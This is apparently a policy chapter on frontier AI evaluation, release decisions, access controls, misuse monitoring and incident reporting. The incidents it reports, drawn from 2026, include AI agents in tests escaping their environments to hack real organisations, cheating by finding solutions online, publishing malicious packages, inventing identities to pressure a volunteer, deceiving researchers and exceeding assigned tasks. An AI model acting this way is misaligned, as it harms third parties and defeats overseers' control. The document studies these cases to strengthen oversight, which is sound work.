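Zero Energy tests a model's ability to attack when someone tells it to. Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do without such an instruction, or against its instructions. Tests of safeguards measure how well filters and other protections resist people who try to defeat them. A good result on one kind of test can't replace the others. For example, a very capable model may be acceptable behind strong filters, but those filters are often off when the developer's own staff test it.

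In September 2026 Anthropic described a behaviour test built around a capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This looks like progress, though 30% is still high. The figures are also hard to interpret because the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

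Anthropic wrote this test after its models had done similar things to real systems. Its earlier pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because none combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Testers can list dangerous abilities fairly easily by asking what an attacker would need, but listing every situation in which a model might behave badly is much harder.

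In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of data filtering, a safeguard that keeps dangerous material out of a model's training data. In open-weight protein models, the filtering worked and was selective, but it might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can carry out. In February of that year, AISI had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An unchanged safeguard that passes its test can therefore fail later, when attackers have better methods.

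### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A high score on an honest test shows that the model can do at least that much, but a low score shows only that these testers, with their tools and budget, didn't get it to succeed. Suppose a model would break into a certain network in 5% of attempts. Testers who run it ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who runs it a hundred times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and those hundred attempts would cost about $5,000 at the price of Astra's quickest run. Defenders might notice long before the hundredth attempt, but an attacker can also spread the attempts over a hundred companies.

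Testers may also fail to find the best way of using the model. The model's performance depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers might not find the best scaffold before release. Long test runs make this more likely. In the Anthropic tests that reached real systems, single runs took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A team with a week or two before launch can run many copies at once, but it can't go through many rounds of studying the failures, improving the scaffold and trying again.

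A different problem arises when a test is saturated, meaning that the best models score close to 100% and the test can no longer show which is more able or by how much. AISI's older cyber tasks have begun to reach this point. Testers then build harder tests, but current models may score zero on them, which gives little idea of how close the models are to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range would have looked reassuring on their own, but the next model AISI reported on solved it in every completed run. Testers can learn far more by measuring partial progress than by counting only full solutions. On The Last Ones, for example, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

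Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use, or do less than they can.

Even a perfect test before release would become out of date, because users can get more out of a model than its developer did. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and GovAI, divide these later improvements into three kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from more computing while the model works on an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
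- *Systems gain* comes from better tools and scaffolds. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
- *Asset gain* comes from things the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Its size is hard to estimate, since outsiders can't test it.

These gains cost little compared with training a new model, and once somebody has worked out a good scaffold, others can copy it. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers estimate what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. This is a better question because a developer can answer it separately for a lone amateur with $1,000 and a month and for a state agency. The answer still depends on a guess about which tools will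 exist in six months.

One objection is that progress still depends mainly on better base models, which would leave testing before release as the most important check. Goemans and colleagues accept that such tests remain relevant and want to add to them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fairly easily repeat the tests when better tools appear and tighten the safeguards if the results are worse. For an open-weight model, later tests can only show what the copies already in circulation can do.

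Anthropic treated this kind of doubt as a reason for caution when it activated ASL-3. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Requiring evidence of safety in this way is right when the possible harm is very large, but applying the same rule to every conceivable risk would block or burden nearly every release.

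### The government institutes

Governments run their own tests partly because developers have an interest in the results of theirs. AISI, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also tests the systems' safeguards and behaviour. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

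AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the developers' consent. Developers can give it more access than any customer gets, including to versions without misuse filters, but they can also refuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The Zero Energy results show that AISI tested OpenAI models with their safeguards off, but they include no other company's models. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in future.

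In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Developers may share more with a partner than with a regulator, and AISI needs their help to test models properly. But if testing is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing result can withhold its model, so the published results may overrepresent models that perform well.

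The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and has since changed its name. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says that the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. This last duty means that the center isn't an entirely neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, even if its measurements are sound.

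Joint tests can reduce that worry a little. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber abilities. CAISI also completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the model's release in June. Once a model's weights are public, an institute can test it without the developer's permission, but the result comes too late to affect the release.

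### When tests reached real systems

Impossible tasks in a capability test are a hazard as well as a waste of computing. In the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were working on a very hard set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and some kept going long after a person would have given up.

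OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The company's monitoring did not raise the decisive alarm until 19 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated the models' behaviour independently.

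The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In the most elaborate case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

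Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgment in September, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed and rerunning parts of the earlier ones with altered evidence. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but it wouldn't make the models more careful elsewhere.

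AISI had its own incident, involving internet access it had granted deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left instructions that later agents found and used, so the rate for Mythos 5 may overstate how often it would start such behaviour unprompted. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

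Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the problem extends beyond one careless laboratory. Capability evaluations run a model with its safeguards off before anyone knows how capable it is. Until 2026, testers treated this as fairly safe because the targets were fictional. OpenAI has called for the industry and outside evaluators to improve their standards for test environments, and Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

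Some of the remedies are simple, such as monitoring runs as they happen, stating clearly which systems are off limits and checking that each task has a permitted solution. Restricting internet access is harder. AISI had allowed it because real attackers have it, and testing a model without it may understate what a criminal could do with the model. AISI's solution is to control connections in finer detail and to require a reason for opening each one.

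AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made these changes, and had resumed most of its testing by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause protected outsiders, but for about two months the British government lacked some of its most realistic evidence about what new models could do.

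## Deciding when, how and to whom a model is released

Developers need more than a test score to decide whether to release a model. If a model solves 81% of the tasks on a hacking test, its developer still has to judge how dangerous the model is and how much danger is acceptable. The developer also has to choose who gets the model, because releasing it to forty security teams is much less risky than releasing it to everyone.

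### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators. The writer breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support or refute each.

For a public chatbot, the broad claim might be that the release won't raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. The simplest evidence would be a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. If the model does help them, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. The case then fails unless the developer can show that filters stop nearly every dangerous request, that thieves can't copy the weights, and that staff would fix a new jailbreak before many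 people used it.

Writing the argument down makes its weak points and limits easier to see. A case that depends on filters doesn't cover the developer's own staff, who may use the model without them, and it is useless for open weights. The main drawback is that the author usually wants the release to go ahead and may leave out awkward claims, so an outside reader has to look for what is missing.

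Anthropic's policy once required an "affirmative case", similar to a safety case, for any model that crossed the threshold for automated research. The company had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This was a better arrangement because the report didn't depend on the threshold judgment. Anthropic's Risk Reports now serve a similar purpose for all its public models.

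Even with plenty of evidence, the final judgment about a model's risk can rest on impression. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use it on difficult scientific problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but called such judgments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic should answer that question in advance. Otherwise, a long series of models that each look only slightly more dangerous than the last could pass the threshold unnoticed.

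### Total risk and added risk

Suppose a model would give attackers a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster if no other model could help them. This 2% is the model's total risk. If a rival already sells a similar model, and releasing this one raises the attackers' chance only from 2% to 2.1%, its added risk is 0.1 percentage points.

Added risk is the right measure of what a developer achieves by withholding a model, since rivals' models would stay on the market. But if ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of a disaster rises from 2% to 3%, and each can truthfully say that it added very little. Each release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. Someone therefore has to track the total risk, and no single developer has much reason to do it.

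Measuring added risk is also hard because it requires a fair comparison between models. NIST estimated the cyber ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one cybersecurity test, but the two scores come from different tasks. A developer therefore can't safely conclude that its model adds no risk just because a rival's model scores a few points higher.

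### The options

Developers can choose among several kinds of release, and often use more than one for the same model.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nobody outside the team testing it | Fix it, retrain it or abandon it |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Restrict or stop its use |
| Vetted users | Customers the developer has approved | Withdraw access from any of them |
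| Staged public release | Wider and wider groups, usually behind filters | Tighten the filters, stop expanding or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing about existing copies |

Internal use is riskier than it looks, because staff may have given the model access to the company's own code. Releasing a model to vetted users first gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. It also shows the developer how people use the model in practice. But approved security teams are unlikely to attempt crimes with it, so a first month without misuse is weak evidence about what the public would do.

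### What a delay is worth

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for longer before releasing it. The model would bring $200 million of benefit a month, but has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A further test would take 1.5 months and have a 60% chance of finding the flaw if there is one.

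The delay costs $300 million (1.5 × $200 million). The test averts $600 million of expected harm (60% of $1 billion), assuming that the developer can fix what it finds. The test is therefore worth running. It breaks even at the probability *p* for which

*p* × 60% × $50 billion = $300 million,

which is 1%.

Tests also raise false alarms. Suppose that 5% of sound models fail the test, and that each false alarm adds three months of delay while the developer looks for a flaw that isn't there. Each false alarm then costs $600 million, which adds about $30 million to the average cost of testing. The break-even probability rises to about 1.1% ($330 million divided by $30 billion). At a 2% chance of harm, the test is still worth about $270 million.

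The arithmetic is easy, but the 2% is a guess. The decision changes somewhere between 1% and 2%, and no current test of a frontier model can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The sum also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- *Rivals.* If half of the harm would happen anyway through another company's model, the test averts only $300 million and no longer pays for itself once the developer counts false alarms.
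- *Partial release.* If vetted users could have the model at little risk during the test, and they account for 30% of the benefit, the delay costs only $210 million. Ignoring false alarms, the break-even probability falls to 0.7%.
- *The size of the worst case.* The sum treats a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the former, especially if the harm included deaths.
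- *Whether the benefit is lost or only postponed.* A patient who dies before a new drug arrives gets nothing from its later arrival, but a firm that automates its accounts in June instead of April loses only two months of savings.

### One model with two kinds of access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, warning that its ability to find and exploit security flaws made a wide release too dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to respond to similar risks by offering more powerful cyber tools to a wider range of defenders, with stricter verification for the stronger tools.

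Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for Mythos, but less than three months later it released Fable 5, a version for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Better safeguards or a greater willingness to accept risk may explain the change, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still one underlying model with different safeguards. In most Claude applications, Fable passes flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable with its safeguards on and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards seem to hinder most scientists little. But these scores are averages, and the safeguards may hinder a virologist much more than a physicist.

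This arrangement lets Anthropic widen or narrow access without training another model. Its weakness is that the public model still has the dangerous abilities behind its filters, so anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak gets something close to Mythos without applying for access.

### A model held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

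The existence of a rival's model doesn't justify releasing one with these faults, because a customer whose AI agent deceives them suffers harm that a better-behaved agent wouldn't have caused. The release therefore adds nearly all the risk. The company expected the biggest improvement in tasks the model would do without human help, where deception is also hardest to notice.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so the cancellation deprived customers only of the improvement from one version to the next, and OpenAI now lists GPT-6.2 Astra among its available models. The decision shows that a large developer will sometimes cancel a launch over a model's behaviour. But the public can't tell from "didn't quite" what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell. Cancelling a public launch also doesn't by itself stop staff from using a model.

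### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the open release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

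| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered Kimi's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. This looks like a success if judged by added risk, because an attacker who wanted the strongest open model on this test would choose DeepSeek's. But the result looks much worse in terms of total risk, since Moonshot's new model solves more than twice as many tasks as its old one and attackers now have two strong open models to choose from. Further training might also restore some of the lost skill.

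Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check Moonshot's figures until then. An independent test before the weights came out, like the one the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3, would avoid this problem.

Whether a release can be reversed also affects whether delay is worthwhile. Suppose the $50 billion of harm in the invented example would build up evenly over a year. A developer that hosts the model might notice after three months and withdraw it, which would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $250 million. The further test would then avert only $150 million of expected harm, half its cost. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so the expected harm stays at $1 billion and the same test is well worth running. This argument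 doesn't apply to sudden disasters, where withdrawal comes too late for any kind of release.

The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Hosting a model also doesn't fully contain its abilities. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. If he is right, Fable helped to improve a model that anyone can download, even though Fable itself is behind filters.

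### Checking customers

To restrict access, developers must distinguish security researchers from criminals, and they can't rely on the model to do this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Developers therefore check people before giving them access.

An identity check establishes who the customer is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the customer's identity document and selfie, and that Anthropic can view the records when necessary, such as to review an appeal. A purpose check, which covers what the customer intends to do, is harder because a defender analyzing malware and a criminal developing it can begin with the same questions.

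Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* combines the two. Applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days and offers three levels of access:

- *Defense Access* is open to individuals as well as organisations.
- *Red Team Access*, named after the teams that test a system by attacking it, is for organisations only.
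- *Specialized Access* requires an in-depth review of each new organisation in collaboration with the US government.

Anthropic is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these applicants are more likely to pass the abilities on or use them for other purposes. It can narrow or withdraw access later.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue and a Red tier. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users and reduces refusals only for Red users, who must belong to an approved organisation. Users need further approval to access GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model.

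An attacker who takes over an approved account gets the same access as its owner, so both companies also set rules for account security. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to adopt login methods that resist phishing. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists hardware security keys among the things individuals should check before they seek help.

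Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments require firms selling frontier-scale computing power or elevated access to risky abilities to run "Know Your Customer" checks, as banks already do. The firms would have to find out who ultimately controls the access and watch for signs of serious misuse. This would make it harder for a customer to hide behind a shell company, which a simple identity check might miss.

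Even good checks turn away many honest people for each criminal they stop, because criminals are rare. If ten of 10,000 applicants are criminals, a check that catches 90% of criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else stops nine criminals and refuses about 500 honest applicants, or roughly 55 for each criminal stopped. Refusing that many people is worthwhile if the model could help a criminal shut down a hospital, but not if the criminal could get similar help from an open model.

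### Who pays for restricted access

Large companies can cope with these checks most easily because they have security staff and an administrator who can apply once for everyone. An independent researcher can get only the lowest tier at either company. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security apps who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor complained that most prompts were refused. Anthropic had sent the developer back to Cursor for verification, and a reply in the thread said enterprise teams would get verification first. This is one complaint, and Anthropic's programme now has a route for users of other companies' tools, but only if the tool supports it.

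Firms that want to sell products built on the strongest cyber models find it harder to get access. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use its models to do security work for customers, but isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers use themselves, such as a code scanner. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access to be used in customer-facing products and refers firms that want to sell them to a separate partner programme, while selling its own security tools under the Daybreak name. The restriction has a good safety reason, since a product could pass the models' abilities to people nobody has checked. It also protects OpenAI from competitors, whether or not the company intends that.

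The conflict of interest is greater when the restricted subject is AI itself. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 pass some requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model. This is consistent with Anthropic's own policy, which treats faster AI research as a danger. But the people most likely to need this help include Anthropic's competitors and academics who study AI. A developer that restricts its rivals' work for safety reasons should at least publish how often the filter triggers and let an outsider review the reasons.

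Customers whom developers turn away can use an open-weight model, which needs no approval. This reduces the harm to researchers and small firms, but attackers can use these models too. Open models now lag closed ones by four to seven months, while in early 2025 the gap was six to ten. Restricted access therefore mainly gives defenders a head start of a few months, and small firms that can't pass the checks lose much of that benefit.

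## Monitoring use and reporting incidents

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it. It can block misuse as it happens, ban the users responsible and fix the safeguard they bypassed. When something serious goes wrong, people outside the company can learn from an incident report.

### From a flagged request to a withdrawn model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help writing ransomware, and a classifier flags the exchange, perhaps halfway through the answer. *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting wrongful refusals, describes three options for the system: keep the answer, replace it with a fixed refusal, or have the model write a safer one. The last option suits requests that are mostly harmless.

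A slower review comes next, and because no user is waiting for it, it can use a more expensive model and look at a whole conversation, or at several from the same account. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic sent cases that needed judgment to human reviewers. Staff can then warn the user, limit the account or close it. Closing an account does little on its own, because the user can open another.

If a user has found a new jailbreak, other people can still use it. Anthropic planned to retrain the classifier on the new pattern and test it again, and to adjust the model's prompting temporarily if the fix took a while. The new test should include harmless requests, because the retrained classifier may start blocking ones that resemble the jailbreak.

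When repairs fail, the developer can switch off a tool, limit the model to vetted users, move customers back to an older version or withdraw the model. These steps apply to internal use too. According to the Center for AI Safety, in August 2026 OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security standards and expanded its monitoring of internal agents. During a live attack, the developer should restrict access before investigating.

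Withdrawing a model can disrupt the deployers that rely on it. A hospital that built its booking system on the model can lose that system overnight, so it needs a tested fallback. Developers also need to prepare, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models.

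### How often classifiers are wrong

Classifiers can miss misuse or wrongly block harmless requests, and they cost money to run. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its classifiers had cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. A newer design, published in January 2026, runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a strong classifier on every exchange. These are the company's own measurements, and attackers will have found new methods since.

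Results also vary by language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a research classifier on formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, where it missed about 5% of harmful prompts. In Amharic, with a Qwen model, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but the model failed to refuse 52.1%, so at least a third of the harmful prompts were flagged but not refused. A developer that reports only its detection rate would miss this problem.

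Some experimental methods are far from ready for general use. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour, such as hidden triggers. Its false-positive rate was 12–22%, against a target of 10%. The paper warns that the system could refuse legitimate queries, and that this could affect some groups of users more than others.

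### A hundred cases in 100 million

When misuse is rare, most of a filter's alarms are false, as with customer checks. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve serious misuse. Its filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. A stronger model then reviews the flagged conversations, keeping 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

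| Stage | Serious misuse | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Kept by the second review | about 86 | about 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real after the first stage, but about one in thirteen is real after the second, a ratio that staff can manage. If each case takes 15 minutes, the company needs about 34 staff working eight-hour shifts every day. Without the second review, it would need more than 3,000. But the second review also discards nine or ten real cases a day, on top of the five that the filter missed.

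Reviewing accounts as well as single conversations can catch some of the misuse that would otherwise be missed. If each misuse conversation has an 86% chance of reaching staff, someone who tries twice has about a 2% chance of escaping notice both times. That assumes the two attempts are independent, which is optimistic, because a trick that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again.

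Users lose privacy because staff read about 1,000 innocent conversations a day, some of them probably about illness, crime or a person's employer. The company also has to store conversations long enough to review them. Longer storage makes it easier to spot a slow attack, but it also exposes more data to theft and court orders. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

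The filter's effect on legitimate work depends on what it does when it triggers. Blocking immediately interrupts about 100,000 harmless conversations a day. If the filter only flags conversations for later review, nobody loses any work, but 95 dangerous answers reach users before anyone looks. Immediate blocking makes sense for biological weapons, while later review may be enough for small-scale fraud. A milder response, such as passing flagged queries to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, makes false alarms less disruptive and allows a more sensitive filter.

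The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. If a million daily conversations are about biology and computer security, and they account for half of the false alarms, the filter wrongly flags 5% of them, fifty times the overall rate. A company should therefore publish its false-alarm rate for these fields separately.

### What an incident report should contain

Much of what outsiders need to know about an incident is inside the company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list questions that remained open after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test:

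- How hard was the test environment to escape, and what prompts or incentives did the models have?
- How did the models' safeguards differ from those of public versions?
- How did the company detect the breach, how long did it take, and had it seen anything similar before?
- How quickly did it warn the victims, and is any harm continuing?
- What will it change before it resumes the work?

The answers affect what the company should do next. If a model under heavy pressure escapes a poorly secured environment, the company mainly needs a more secure one. If the model escapes a well-secured environment after an ordinary instruction, the company may need to stop using the model.

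California's law, SB 53, calls for much less. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the reporting form covers the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company could complete the form truthfully and leave nearly every question on the list unanswered. But a short form is quick to file, and the company may amend it later. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, a thorough report once the emergency is over, and powers for officials to investigate.

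### Near misses

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face break-in may not meet all these conditions. The models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, which isn't clearly deception. The break-in caused limited financial damage and no injury, so its connection to a future catastrophe is also debatable. Investigators might be able to resolve both points, but only with the kind of information a report is supposed to provide.

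Their alternative is to require a report when an event would change outsiders' understanding of the risk, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. This is a better test, but it's vague, and a cautious company might report every odd result. Under their proposal, a regulator could refine the categories and drop types of event once people understand them. Companies could also report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate.

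Aviation shows the value of reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976, the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and issues alerts. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

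An AI incident reporting system could copy aviation's use of a neutral recipient and limited protection from punishment. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are few frontier developers and readers could often guess which one had an unusual incident. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing the next crash, while a developer's managers may mostly fear the publicity.

### Who receives the report

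In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may pass them to the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Confidentiality encourages developers to be frank, but a report has little value if the office can't act on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

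The victims of an incident are often the people most able to limit the damage. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September 2026 OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. The criteria for notification included cases where a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls or might have made an online service less available. A website owner who receives such a notice can fix the vulnerability, which a state office cannot do for them.

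### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's deadline will be 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

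With a three-day deadline, a warning goes out while other companies can still use it, but the report may contain little beyond guesses. A fifteen-day deadline leaves time to find the cause. When the deadline starts running can matter just as much as its length. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates New York's final amendment, describes a "reasonable belief" standard. If the deadline starts running only when a company forms that belief, a company that is slow to reach a conclusion will also be slow to report.

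The Hugging Face case suggests that detecting an incident can be a bigger problem than meeting either deadline. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July 2026, and the company went public on 21 July. If both laws had applied from the day of the alarm, the reports would have been due on 22 July in New York and 3 August in California. But evidence of the hack had been in OpenAI's logs for more than a week, according to Saunders in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, a newsletter that relays reporting by Reuters. Hugging Face had called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

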